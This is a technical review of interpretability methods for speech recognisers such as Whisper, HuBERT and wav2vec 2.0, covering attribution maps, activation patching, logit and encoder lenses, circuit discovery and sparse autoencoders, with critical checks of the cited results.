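|---|---|---|
| First formant of vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Strongest frequency in "sh" | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Strongest frequency in "f" | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| Strongest frequency as "t" begins its release | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Strongest frequency as "p" begins its release | 22.1% | 22.0% |

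The recogniser relied on roughly the same cues as people do, at least for sounds with a clear frequency peak. The noise of an "f" spreads over many frequencies, so there is little to compare with the cues people use. For consonants such as "t" and "p", the burst when the mouth opens affected the output more than the near-silence before it.

The percentages are easier to compare with one another than to judge alone, because the top cells are concentrated in the moments when the speaker says the word. A frequency picked at random in those moments would match a top cell well over 3% of the time. If the word takes up a tenth of the recording and contains all the top cells, they make up 30% of the cells in that tenth, so a random frequency would match about as often as the fourth formant did.

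Fucci and colleagues suggest that the recogniser captures men's vowels better than women's, which might be related to differences in its accuracy for men and women. Formants are also harder to measure in high-pitched voices, so part of the vowel gap may come from the measurement. The recogniser had 113 million parameters and was not Whisper. Its designers expect similar results from other models but have not tested them.

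### Choosing the unit

A text model receives tokens, and people can read tokens, so the same unit usually serves both. No unit of sound does. The choices for "turn the lights off" differ enormously in number:

| Unit | Number in the utterance | What a score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform sample | 24,000 | Very little that a person can interpret |
| Whisper frame | 75 | When something mattered |
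| Time-frequency patch (SPES) | 600 to 900 | When, and at which frequencies |
| Phoneme (speech sound) | About 11 | Which sound mattered |
| Word | 4 | Which word mattered |

*Explainability for Speech Models* (Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) recommends scoring the smallest units first, then combining the scores by phoneme or word. Models process short frames, and nobody knows in advance whether they rely on stretches shorter or longer than a word, a difference that masking whole words would hide. The paper also recommends keeping the frequency dimension, because a map of the waveform cannot show whether the model used pitch or a formant.

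This is sensible if the small-unit scores are trustworthy. Repeated measurements suggest that they often aren't.

### Do the scores agree?

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned the same wav2vec 2.0 model nine times per dataset, changing only the random seed. The tasks were to identify the speaker's gender, the speaker (out of 40), and the action, object and location in a spoken command. All versions were about 99% accurate or better, and they nearly always gave the same answers. A reliable attribution method should therefore highlight similar parts of a recording for each version.

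For each of the 36 pairs of versions, the researchers compared the 20% of units with the highest scores, $T_i$ and $T_j$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i|}$$

With many small units, random scores would give about 20%. The team tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Feature Ablation, which hides one piece at a time, and LIME, which masks random combinations of pieces and fits a linear model to the results. They applied each method to the waveform, the spectrogram and the output of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers.

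Integrated Gradients had the highest agreement, but it stayed below 50% for most tasks. Its agreement peaked at about 70%, for gender, and varied widely between pairs. LIME was barely better than random in most cases. Combining the scores into frames or words afterwards, as Fucci and Savoldi recommend, did not help, and agreement on the spoken commands never exceeded 60%.

Masking whole words from the start worked much better for the commands, especially for the action and the object. Having fewer units cannot explain this, since the combined scores covered the same words. Shen and colleagues think that the effect of hiding a tiny piece of sound is too small and noisy to measure well, while hiding a whole word such as "lights" removes the evidence all at once. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable.

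Agreement may sometimes be low even when the method works. A voice reveals the speaker's gender throughout a recording, so two versions of a model could learn to rely on different moments and both be right. The test assumes that they rely on similar moments, which is more plausible for recognizing commands than for identifying gender.

Agreement between runs also does not show that a map is correct. *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) compared maps with TIMIT's hand-marked phonemes, using one sentence read by 630 speakers. Standard LIME put the right segment among its top three 62% of the time. Masking only within a short sliding window raised this to 76%, and replacing the hand-marked segments with 70-millisecond slices raised it to 96%. The last gain is partly an artefact, because nearly 40% of the phonemes overlapped more than one slice and finding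 any of those slices counted as a success.

### Words that barely depend on their own sound

Wu and colleagues assumed that the evidence for a phoneme lies where the speaker produces it. For words, this often fails. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the audio of a word with silence and measured how much less likely the model found that word:

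$$\text{AEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t}, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t}, \tilde{x})}$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_K$ are the word's tokens, $b_{<t}$ is all the correct text before token $t$, and $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the original and edited recordings. If silence lowers the probability of a one-token word from 0.9 to 0.3, the audio made the word three times as likely. The researchers counted a factor of two or less as weak dependence.

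Across models, for 33 to 49% of the single words a model transcribed correctly, the output depended only weakly on the word's own audio. The average was 36% for Whisper large-v3 and 38% for Voxtral Small. This share had no clear relation to the word error rate, so an accurate recogniser can still rely heavily on other evidence.

The score also predicted which words the models would still write after the edit. They produced 76 to 83% of the words in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with about 1% in the highest. They may not have guessed these words from the text alone, because neighbouring sounds carry traces of a word and the automatic timings may leave a little of it behind.

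In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) built ten-second scenes and asked five audio-language models about sounds other than speech, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They hid short windows of audio in random orders and averaged each window's effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". Most wrong answers came with above-average scores on the relevant sounds, so the models had apparently found the evidence but misused it. However, this threshold is low, because a sound that fills a tenth of the scene passes with just over a tenth of the total score.

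Asking a model which parts of a recording it used is less reliable than measuring them. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested three models and found that hiding the parts of a clip a model had cited affected its answer less than hiding the parts identified from its attention.

Similar methods can trace an output to components inside a model, or identify the phonemes that lead a detector to classify a voice as fake (2026).

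### Context mixing

If a model's output for a word does not depend on that word's sound, the evidence for it must come from elsewhere. Context mixing is the extent to which the vector at one position draws on other positions. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studied it with French words that sound the same in the singular and plural. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), "livres" sounds the same as "livre", so the model has to get the plural from "les".

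Attention weights would seem the obvious measure, but they ignore how large the value vectors are and what the rest of the layer does. The researchers therefore also used Value Zeroing. It sets the value vectors of one word $j$ to zero in a single layer and measures how much the output vectors of another word $i$ change:

$$S_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{n \in I}\left(1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_n, \tilde{x}_n^{\neg j})\right)$$

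The set $I$ contains the positions that belong to word $i$. The vectors $\tilde{x}_n$ and $\tilde{x}_n^{\neg j}$ are the outputs before and after the change. In the example, $i$ is "livres" and $j$ is "les".

Across 1,000 clips that all the models had transcribed correctly, raw attention was nearly uniform and so of little use to the researchers. Value Zeroing showed a clear difference between models with and without a decoder that writes text. In the middle layers of XLSR-53, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0 that has no such decoder, the representation of "livres" depended strongly on the sound of "les". This dependence was mostly absent in Whisper's encoder, and Whisper's decoder relied on the written word "les", which it had just produced.

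Mohebbi and colleagues confirmed this by removing the cue. Silencing "les" in the recording greatly reduced XLSR-53's confidence in "livres" but had little effect on Whisper's. Replacing the written "les" with an unknown token sharply reduced Whisper's confidence.

A spectrogram map for Whisper could therefore be misleading. Methods such as SPES keep the earlier text fixed while masking the sound, so the audio of "les" would receive a low score for the plural, even though Whisper needed that audio to write "les". SPES partly addresses this by masking earlier tokens in separate runs, which can show that the plural came directly from the written "les" but does not trace "les" back to the sound.

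## Testing cause and effect inside speech recognisers

Masking a sound shows whether it affected the transcript. To find which parts of the model that effect depended on, researchers change a vector inside the network while it runs and check whether the output changes.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *PatchLens* on a text model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They replaced one vector in layer 20 with the vector from the word "Tower" in a second sentence, and the model predicted "Paris". Nothing else had changed, so the new vector must have carried the information that led to "Paris".

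Glazer and colleagues use a general form that can also mix the two vectors:

$$\tilde{a}_C = (1-\alpha)\,a_C^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

$C$ is a component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward network. Its output is $a_C^{\text{orig}}$ for the recording under study and $a_C^{\text{ref}}$ for a reference recording. When $\alpha = 1$, the reference output replaces the original completely.

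Ablation removes the component's contribution instead:

$$\tilde{a}_C = 0$$

If setting a component's output to zero makes the transcript worse, the model may have needed that component, or the later layers may have been disrupted by an input they rarely received in training. Some researchers therefore replace the output with its average or with the component's output for another input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) lists both alternatives.

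Patching is easiest to interpret when the two inputs differ in one respect and their positions line up. Two recordings rarely meet either condition, so the choice of reference matters a lot.

### Cutting words out of Whisper's encoder

The simplest reference is silence. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Ellena Reid (2023) used silence to test the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters. She ran the encoder on padding alone and copied some of the resulting vectors into the encoder's final output for a real recording. Replacing the first 50 frames (one second) removed the opening words "hot ones" from the transcript. Replacing half a second in the middle removed "answer hot questions" and left the other words unchanged.

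The decoder therefore needs only a short stretch of encoder output for each word. Those frames may still contain information from elsewhere in the recording, because attention mixes frames, so Reid also limited how far each frame could attend. With 75 frames (1.5 seconds) on each side, the transcript was still recognisable. With 20 it shrank to three words, and with 10 it was empty. She concluded that the encoder works locally, but this goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the 75-frame transcript had already lost "hot ones" and contained several wrong words. The test also covered only one recording.

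Reid also looked for neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward network, that respond to a single speech sound. She ran 10,000 two-second clips through the encoder and listened to those that activated each neuron most. Of the first 50 neurons in one layer, she matched 37 to speech sounds, two to noise and one to a microphone turning on, and found no clear match for the other ten. In the decoder's first layer, she found neurons that respond to words about food, to numbers and to verbs for moving things.

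Clips with weaker activations made the neurons harder to label. One encoder neuron responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and another to "c" and "g". Speakers make the sounds within each group in roughly the same part of the mouth, so these neurons may respond to a feature the sounds share. Reid did not switch any neurons off, so it is unclear whether the transcript depends on them.

### A matched pair of recordings

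People often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because their lips are already closing for the "p", and listeners still hear "clean". In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) used closely matched recordings to test whether a wav2vec 2.0 model trained to transcribe English also recovers the intended consonant. It did so more often when the next sound explained the change, as in "cleam pan", than when it did not, as in "cleam spoon". Even without that explanation, the model wrote the intended consonant 40% of the time.

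For patching, the researchers chose two recordings with the same mispronounced word, "thim packet" and "thim leaflet". The model wrote "thin packet" for the first and "thim leaflet" for the second. They then reran the model on "thim leaflet", each time replacing one component's output with its output for "thim packet", and checked whether the model now wrote "thin".

In layers 1 to 5, replacing the output of a feed-forward network at the "l" of "leaflet" could change the letter. This required replacing seven frames. Replacing one had no effect, and replacing the whole word worked no better than seven. In layers 6 to 12, the replacement worked only at the frames of "thim". By then, information about the next consonant had reached the earlier word. Two attention heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, appear to have moved it there.

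This comes close to a full explanation of a single letter. In other examples, the feed-forward networks showed the same pattern, but the important heads varied. Pouw and colleagues also changed only one component at a time, so they could not tell how the components work together.

Context from further away had no such effect. The team recorded sentences in which "rum" could be a mispronounced "run" and preceded them with a sentence that made "run" more likely. The model gave the intended consonant an average probability of 0.14 with that sentence and 0.17 without it. In a preliminary check, Whisper recovered intended consonants more often than wav2vec 2.0 but was equally unaffected by the preceding sentence.

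### "White lice" and "white rice"

Glazer and colleagues tested whether sentence context can override the sound of a word. They had a synthetic voice read 700 sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the more plausible word in 153 sentences and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

The researchers then patched components with their outputs for white noise and counted how often the spoken word returned.

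| Spoken word restored by patching | Whisper (153 errors) | Qwen2-Audio (251 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |
| Either | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |

The encoder result is surprising because, if the encoder represented only sound, adding noise to it should make "lice" harder to recognise. Glazer and colleagues infer that the encoder also represents which words are likely in context, and that the noise disrupts this information.

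This depends on what counts as a restored sentence. The researchers patched all the encoder's components but do not state how many had to work, and a sentence may have counted if any one of them did. Whisper's encoder has 32 layers with an attention block and a feed-forward network each, which gives 64 attempts per sentence. If each attempt succeeded by accident with probability $p$, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

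$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of $n = 64$ independent patching attempts has a $p = 3\%$ chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, about the same as the reported rate. Also patching each of the 640 attention heads separately would lower the required $p$ to about 0.3%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but a high overall rate could come from many weak effects.

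The choice of sentences adds to the problem. "Lice" and "rice" sound alike, and in some of the 153 errors "rice" may have scored only slightly higher than "lice". A random disturbance would then correct some of these errors, and it could not add new ones because the set contains only errors.

The encoder and decoder results also overlap heavily. If the last row counts every sentence restored by patching either part, then encoder patching and decoder patching fixed 120 of the same Whisper errors. Both parts might encode expectations, but the overlap would also occur if almost any disturbance were enough to fix these errors.

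The most useful control would be to apply the same patches to sentences in which Whisper correctly wrote "lice". If just as many of these changed to "rice", the noise would be shifting close decisions in both directions. Researchers should also choose one component and one value of $\alpha$ using half the errors, then test them on the other half. Glazer and colleagues came closer to this when they reported the effect of individual layers and attention heads on repetition loops.

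Other studies include such controls. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) compares its most effective channels with the same number of random ones. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies audio-language models, repeats its swap in the first layer and finds almost no effect, so swapping vectors does not by itself change the output. Glazer and colleagues report no comparable control for the lice/rice test.

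Modest independent evidence suggests that the encoder uses context. Mohebbi and colleagues found that Whisper gets French plurals mainly from text it has already written, but they also saw slight signs of the same information in the encoder. In the medium-sized model, the word that reveals the plural contributed more than it did in an untrained network, but only in layers 19 to 21, 23 and 24. A probe for singular and plural also improved abruptly at layer 20.

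In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) used the encoder of Whisper large-v2 to match spoken sentences with their spoken translations. They paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, and removed sentences with names or other words that sound alike in both languages. Matching with the last layers was still far better than chance, so these layers must encode some meaning. The result does not show that the meaning of a sentence changes how the encoder represents an unexpected word in it.

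The encoder probably holds some contextual information, but 85% is not a good estimate of the share of errors that start there. A more direct test would be to run the encoder on the same recording with everything except "lice" silenced, then insert the resulting frames for "lice" into the normal run, where they would line up exactly. If the transcript changed to "lice", the context had altered that word in the encoder. If "rice" remained, the decoder would be the more likely source of the error.

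### When the decoder settles on a token

The logit lens reads a model's provisional output at each layer. It takes the matrix $E$ that turns the decoder's last vector into token scores and applies it to the residual stream $r_t^l$ at an earlier layer $l$:

$$z_t^l = E\,r_t^l$$

The layer at which the model settles on a token, called the saturation layer, is the first from which the top token stays the same to the end:

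$$l_t^* = \min\{\,l : \arg\max z_t^k = \arg\max z_t^L \ \text{for all } k \ge l\,\}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The method needs little adaptation for Whisper's decoder, which generates tokens as a text model does. To compare how candidate tokens sound, though, Glazer and colleagues had to convert each one to phonemes. They then counted the differences, giving half weight to those between similar sounds, such as two vowels.

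Across 600 recordings in six languages, the lens showed that the probability of the final output token stayed low until about layer 20 in both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, then rose sharply. On average, Whisper's top token stopped changing around layer 25 of 32, earlier than Qwen2-Audio's. At about the same depth, the other leading candidates began to sound more like the top token. The last layers may therefore choose mainly among similar-sounding words, although the lens cannot show that these layers cause the choice.

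Readings from early layers can be misleading. At Whisper's first layer, the top token has a probability of almost 1, which drops sharply over the next few layers. The vector at the first layer may still mostly represent the token the decoder has just written.

The lens also revealed some information about the token after the current one. That token was often among the top ten candidates from about layer 21 in Qwen2-Audio, but only from about layer 29 in Whisper. Qwen2-Audio's decoder started as a text language model, which may explain why the token appeared there at an earlier layer.

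### Reading the encoder through the decoder

The logit lens cannot read the encoder, whose frames do not correspond to tokens. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, solved this by passing an intermediate encoder layer straight to the whole decoder:

$$\text{output}_i = \text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)_i)\big)$$

Here $\text{Enc}(x)_i$ is the encoder's state after layer $i$, and $f$ is the rescaling that normally follows the last layer. Glazer and colleagues call their version the encoder lens. They report that the decoder had trouble producing grammatical text without this rescaling.

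Langedijk and colleagues ran Whisper medium, which has 24 encoder layers, on a recording of "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy".

| Encoder layer | Decoder's output |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Nothing |
| 9 and 11 | "tornado" |
| 12 and 13 | Long, rambling sentences, with repetition at layer 13 |
| 14 | "tony i am glad you are here" |
| 15 to 19 | The sentence, with "news" instead of "in use" |
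| 21 to 24 | The correct sentence |

Most of their recordings, in nine languages, followed a similar pattern. In tests by Glazer and colleagues on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, Whisper large-v3 produced correct text at much later layers. Up to about layer 22, the output was mostly empty or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote fluent text that began like the recording but then diverged. For a speaker who said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to describe a troubled day, layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." About 60% of the recordings showed repetition loops, which began at layer 27 and were most common at layer 30. Only the last two layers reliably gave proper transcripts.

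Qwen2-Audio's early layers produced stock phrases. Glazer and colleagues report that "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of the 400 files, whatever the language. They suspect the model memorised it from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. For one Spanish recording, the phrase appeared at 15 of the 33 layers tested.

The exact count is doubtful. The breakdown by language lists this phrase for 263 Chinese files and another phrase for 89 English and 95 Spanish files, which would require at least 447 files in total. The phrase is clearly common, but some of the figures may be counts of something other than files.

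Langedijk and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as the encoder's unfinished interpretation of the sound, because earlier layers may represent the same information in a form that the decoder was not trained to process. The decoder can then produce empty or invented text. In a separate experiment with a small model that solves logic puzzles, their decoder produced correctly formatted answers even when its input was random noise.

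Results from probes support the warning, since probes can already distinguish accents fairly well at layer 20 of Whisper large-v3, where the encoder lens shows almost nothing. A layer can therefore contain information that the lens does not reveal. The sentence about the bathroom shows what the decoder writes when it receives unfamiliar vectors, and the encoder may never have represented its content.

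Skipping the last layers can nevertheless improve transcripts. Shim and colleagues tested this with Whisper large-v2 on seven languages that it transcribes poorly. They used separate recordings to choose the best layer from 24 to 32. The character error rate fell for five languages. For Javanese, it fell from 41.3% to 36.1% at layer 29, and one example transcript contained fewer Indonesian words. Large-v3 often looped at this depth, so the pattern may differ even between versions of Whisper.

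### Whisper adapted to recognise emotion

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Scenes*, applied a similar lens to a Whisper encoder that classifies speech as angry, happy, neutral or sad. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small correction to the attention layers. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices:

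$$\Delta W = BA$$

In Whisper large-v2, training only a classifier on the unchanged encoder gave an average accuracy of 58.2% across the four emotions, and the correction raised this to 77.4%.

To see where the improvement arose, Ma and colleagues fed each layer's vectors to the trained classifier and compared the result with the final prediction. In the adapted encoder, agreement rose sharply from about layer 27 and was nearly perfect at the top layer. In the unchanged encoder, it began to rise around layer 23 but later declined. The corrections also changed the output of the late layers most. The researchers call this delayed specialisation, in which the early layers keep general information and the last few turn it into a decision about emotion.

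The late changes are well supported, but the delay in the decision is less certain. The classifier was trained only on the final layer, so it may fail on earlier layers even if they already distinguish the emotions. Training a separate probe on each layer would show whether they do. The analysis covered 100 recordings and did not include interventions. Setting $\Delta W$ to zero in one layer at a time would show which corrections matter.

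### No complete circuit for transcription

A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The usual test, which *CircuitKIT* calls faithfulness, is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour remains.

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, searched for circuits in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Their method learns an on/off switch for every weight and connection by minimising

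$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards a circuit that gives the right answers, the second penalises useful information left outside it, and the third keeps it small. The constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ set the balance between these terms. Each task involved choosing a label, such as one of 15 vowels.

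| Task | Encoder | Weights kept | Full encoder | Circuit | Circuit from an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | HuBERT | 7.6% | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| Vowel | wav2vec 2.0 | 3.1% | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| Keyword | HuBERT | 5.0% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Emotion | HuBERT | 1.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% |
| Real or fake speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 1.4% | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |

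The last three columns give accuracy on new recordings. Most circuits did better than those from untrained networks, so the search does find something the encoders learned in training. But the search also creates new abilities, since choosing which weights to keep in an untrained network was enough to identify vowels with 74 to 77% accuracy. The wav2vec 2.0 vowel circuit was 30 percentage points more accurate than the full encoder, so it can hardly explain how that encoder normally works. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that learning the switches may act like extra training.

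Nobody appears to have published a complete circuit for transcription in Whisper or any other recogniser. Such a circuit would have to connect the sound to the written words through the encoder, cross-attention and the decoder's own text, and still work with everything else ablated. Researchers are even further from one for transducers and CTC models, two other designs that most commercial recognisers use. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) notes that researchers had begun to trace where Whisper's text loses its connection to the sound, but had no comparable account for either design.

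## Splitting audio activations into features people can name

A circuit is easier to understand if each of its parts responds to one recognisable thing, but neurons in speech models often don't. Mozilla's *Insider Whisper* reports that many neurons in the smallest Whisper model respond to something recognisable but also to other things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these responses by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

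### Why one neuron responds to unrelated sounds

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own number. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per frame, and the hiss of an "s" adds (1, 1) while a dog's bark adds (1, −1). A researcher who looked only at the first number would find a neuron that responds to both hisses and barks. The second number rises for the hiss and falls for the bark, so a researcher who looked at both numbers could tell the sounds apart.

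A third sound could use the direction (1, 0). If a hiss and a bark occur at the same moment, their directions add up to (2, 0), which looks like a loud version of the third sound. The arrangement therefore works only if few features occur at once, and a sparse autoencoder relies on the same assumption.

### How the autoencoder works

In text models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that sparse autoencoders found features easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. The largest such study of speech encoders so far is *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), which trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of several HuBERT and Whisper models and analysed the 12-layer versions, HuBERT base and Whisper small, in detail.

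Each frame in these two models is a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into 6,144 feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector:

$$f = \text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to minimise the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the speech model's space. The rebuilt frame is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value, plus a constant vector.

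Without a limit on active features, the autoencoder could copy its input perfectly and reveal nothing. The BatchTopK rule limits them by keeping only the largest feature values in each training batch and setting the rest to zero. A batch of 2,500 frames has about 15 million feature values, and the rule keeps 125,000 of them, an average of 50 per frame. A frame with speech over music can use more than the average, and a silent one fewer. Expanding to 32 times the original width, instead of eight, made little difference to reconstruction quality.

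Each autoencoder processed about 2,800 hours of audio in 200,000 batches. Roughly 40% of the audio was speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds, and this mix probably influences which features the autoencoder finds.

### Do the same features come back?

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, so a second training run could produce a different set of features. To compare two runs, Aparin and colleagues recorded the frames in which each feature was active. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of frames for two features, their overlap score is

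$$\chi = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a feature from the first run is active in frames 2, 3, 4 and 5, and one from the second run in frames 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both are active in three frames and at least one is active in five, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A feature active only in frames 5 and 6 would score 0.2 against the first. A feature counted as recurring if any feature from the other run scored above 0.5 against it. Chance matches should be rare, since two unrelated features that are each active in 1% of frames would score only about 0.005.

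*AudioSAE* reports in its abstract that over 50% of features recur. Its detailed counts cover only HuBERT, and they show that the share that recurs depends on the layer and on the audio used for the comparison.

| HuBERT layer | Recurring, speech | Recurring, music | Recurring, other sounds | Matched in Whisper, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 25% | 23% | 2% |
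| 7 | 48% | 41% | 37% | 1% |
| 10 | 70% | 55% | 44% | 2% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% | 30% | 3% |

These are shares of all 6,144 features, including some that never become active, so the share of active features that recur may be higher. Even so, a feature found in layer 1 in a single run is weak evidence about HuBERT.

Hardly any HuBERT features match a Whisper feature. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training data and tasks. The score may also exaggerate the difference because it requires the features to be active in the same frames. If two features respond to the same 80-millisecond sound but one starts 40 milliseconds later, they share two frames out of six and score 0.33. Allowing a small shift in time would show how much of the mismatch is due to timing.

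### How many features hold a vowel?

If each feature represented one concept, deleting a few features would remove that concept and leave the others intact. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. They ranked the features by how well each distinguished the letter "A" from the other vowels, deleted them in that order, and retrained a classifier after each deletion.

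The classifier almost entirely stopped recognising "A" after 1,152 features, or 19%, were deleted, but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were gone. The abstract's "only 19-27% of features to erase a concept" refers to this interval for one vowel, not to a range across concepts. Removing information about a speaker's accent required deleting about 2,000 features, or a third.

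The numbers also depend on the classifier. With regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the classifier lost a vowel after only 160 to 400 deletions (3 to 6%). Aparin and colleagues consider this too optimistic, since the penalty may stop the classifier from using information that is still there. But without the penalty, the classifier had more features than training examples, which made its results unstable.

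By contrast, one or two top-ranked features were enough to recognise a vowel. Deleting the vowel is hard because many other features also carry traces of it. According to earlier work cited by Aparin and colleagues, deleting tens of features can be enough to remove a concept such as gender from a text model.

*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, compared seven audio encoders and found a similar spread. One encoder, which links sounds to written descriptions, concentrated the evidence for a label in about eight features on average, while speech encoders used larger and more mixed sets. Corrupting the sound barely changed the direction of one Whisper encoder's vectors, but it deactivated the features a classifier relied on. A feature that works as a detector on clean recordings may therefore fail on noisy ones.

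### How a feature gets a name

In a text model, a researcher can read the passages where a feature is active. An audio feature is active in certain 20-millisecond frames, which are too short to recognise by ear, so the researcher has to choose how much surrounding sound to include in each clip.

The simplest way to name a feature is to listen to the clips that activate it most. But these clips often share several properties, such as a laugh, a woman's voice and a quiet room, and weaker activations may come from something else. Aparin and colleagues therefore also searched for features that separate clips with a given label from the rest. One HuBERT feature detected whispered speech with an F1 score of 0.6. F1 balances the share of detections that are correct against the share of whispered examples found, so a score of 0.6 means many false detections, many missed whispers, or both. They also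 found features for laughter, sighs and sneezes, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds.

Averaging one-second spectrogram windows centred on the frames where a feature is active can reveal a pattern that no label describes. For one feature in layer 11 of HuBERT, most of the energy in the average came after the centre, so the feature marked the start of speech. Another feature marked the end. The method works best when a feature activates at the same point in one pattern. If a feature responds to both a hiss and a hum, the average shows a sound that may never have occurred.

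For speech sounds, software can align a transcript with the recording and give every frame a phoneme. A feature gets a phoneme's name if that phoneme accounts for more than half of its active frames. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the right label in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This sounds better than it is, because wrong labels on the other active features cost nothing. If 50 active features had random labels from a list of 40 phonemes, the chance that at least one was right would be

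$$1 - \left(\frac{39}{40}\right)^{50} \approx 72\%$$

The real test counted only features above a threshold, so it may have scored fewer than 50. The share of correct labels would be more informative.

Captioning models can name thousands of features without a human listener. Aparin and colleagues joined a feature's active frames into two-second pieces, had a captioning model describe each piece, and had a language model summarise the descriptions. The names included "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping". However, a feature for the syllable "ba" was named "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mostly from music and other sounds. Joining the frames can also make isolated vowels from different people sound like a conversation.

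Some features may have no suitable name. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2026) reports patterns with no clear counterpart in music theory or ordinary language. A captioning model will still describe such a feature, and the description may look as convincing as a correct one.

### Phonetic features and voices

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, studied the last feed-forward layer of a larger HuBERT. He expanded 1,024 numbers to 4,096 features and trained on about 762,000 frames from TIMIT. Instead of keeping a fixed number of values, he added a penalty on their total size:

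$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

He chose $\lambda$ so that about 3% of features were active at a time. Among the features whose activity varied most, some responded most strongly to affricates, such as the "ch" in "cheese". Others responded to every category of speech sound, so the autoencoder had only partly separated the mixed responses.

Sparse autoencoders also work on vectors that summarise a whole voice. *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings* (Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani, 2025) applied them to TitaNet, a speaker recognition model, and found features that each responded to a single property.

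### Features in audio-language models

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model. To choose clips for naming a feature, they multiplied its average value $\mu$ in a clip by the share $c$ of positions where it was active:

$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

Suppose a clip has ten positions. If the feature has the value 8 in one position and 0 elsewhere, $\mu$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 0.1, so $r$ is 0.08. If it has the value 1 in eight positions and 0 elsewhere, $\mu$ is still 0.8, but $c$ is also 0.8, so $r$ is 0.64. The score therefore ranks clips with one brief spike lower, although that spike may be what matters for a feature that detects door slams.

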